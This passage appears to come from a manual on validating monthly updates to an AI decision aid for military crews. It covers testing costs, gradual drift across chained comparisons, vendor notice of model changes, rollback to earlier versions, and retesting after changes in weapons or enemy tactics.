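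With monthly updates, a full test of each one would be impossible, because twelve tests a year with 256 operators each would need more than 3,000 operator sessions. Most updates will therefore get only the comparison without operators, plus results from a small group of crews who regularly face seeded errors.

Testers who compare each monthly update only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. If the rule allows each update's error rate to be up to half a percentage point higher than the one before, twelve updates could all pass and still raise the rate from 8% to 14%. Crews would then do worse than they did without the aid, when their error rate was 12%. Testers can avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one that passed a full test with operators.

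Validation depends on knowing when the software has changed. A company that hosts a model on its own servers may be able to alter it without the crew noticing, so the contract has to require notice of each change and access to the earlier version. Under the manual, testers should support returning to an earlier version if performance deteriorates. This is safe only if that version still works with the current data and crews remember how it behaves.

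A new test may also be necessary when the software has not changed. If an air wing receives a missile with a different range, or an enemy begins to hide launchers under heated covers, crews are no longer doing the task that was tested.
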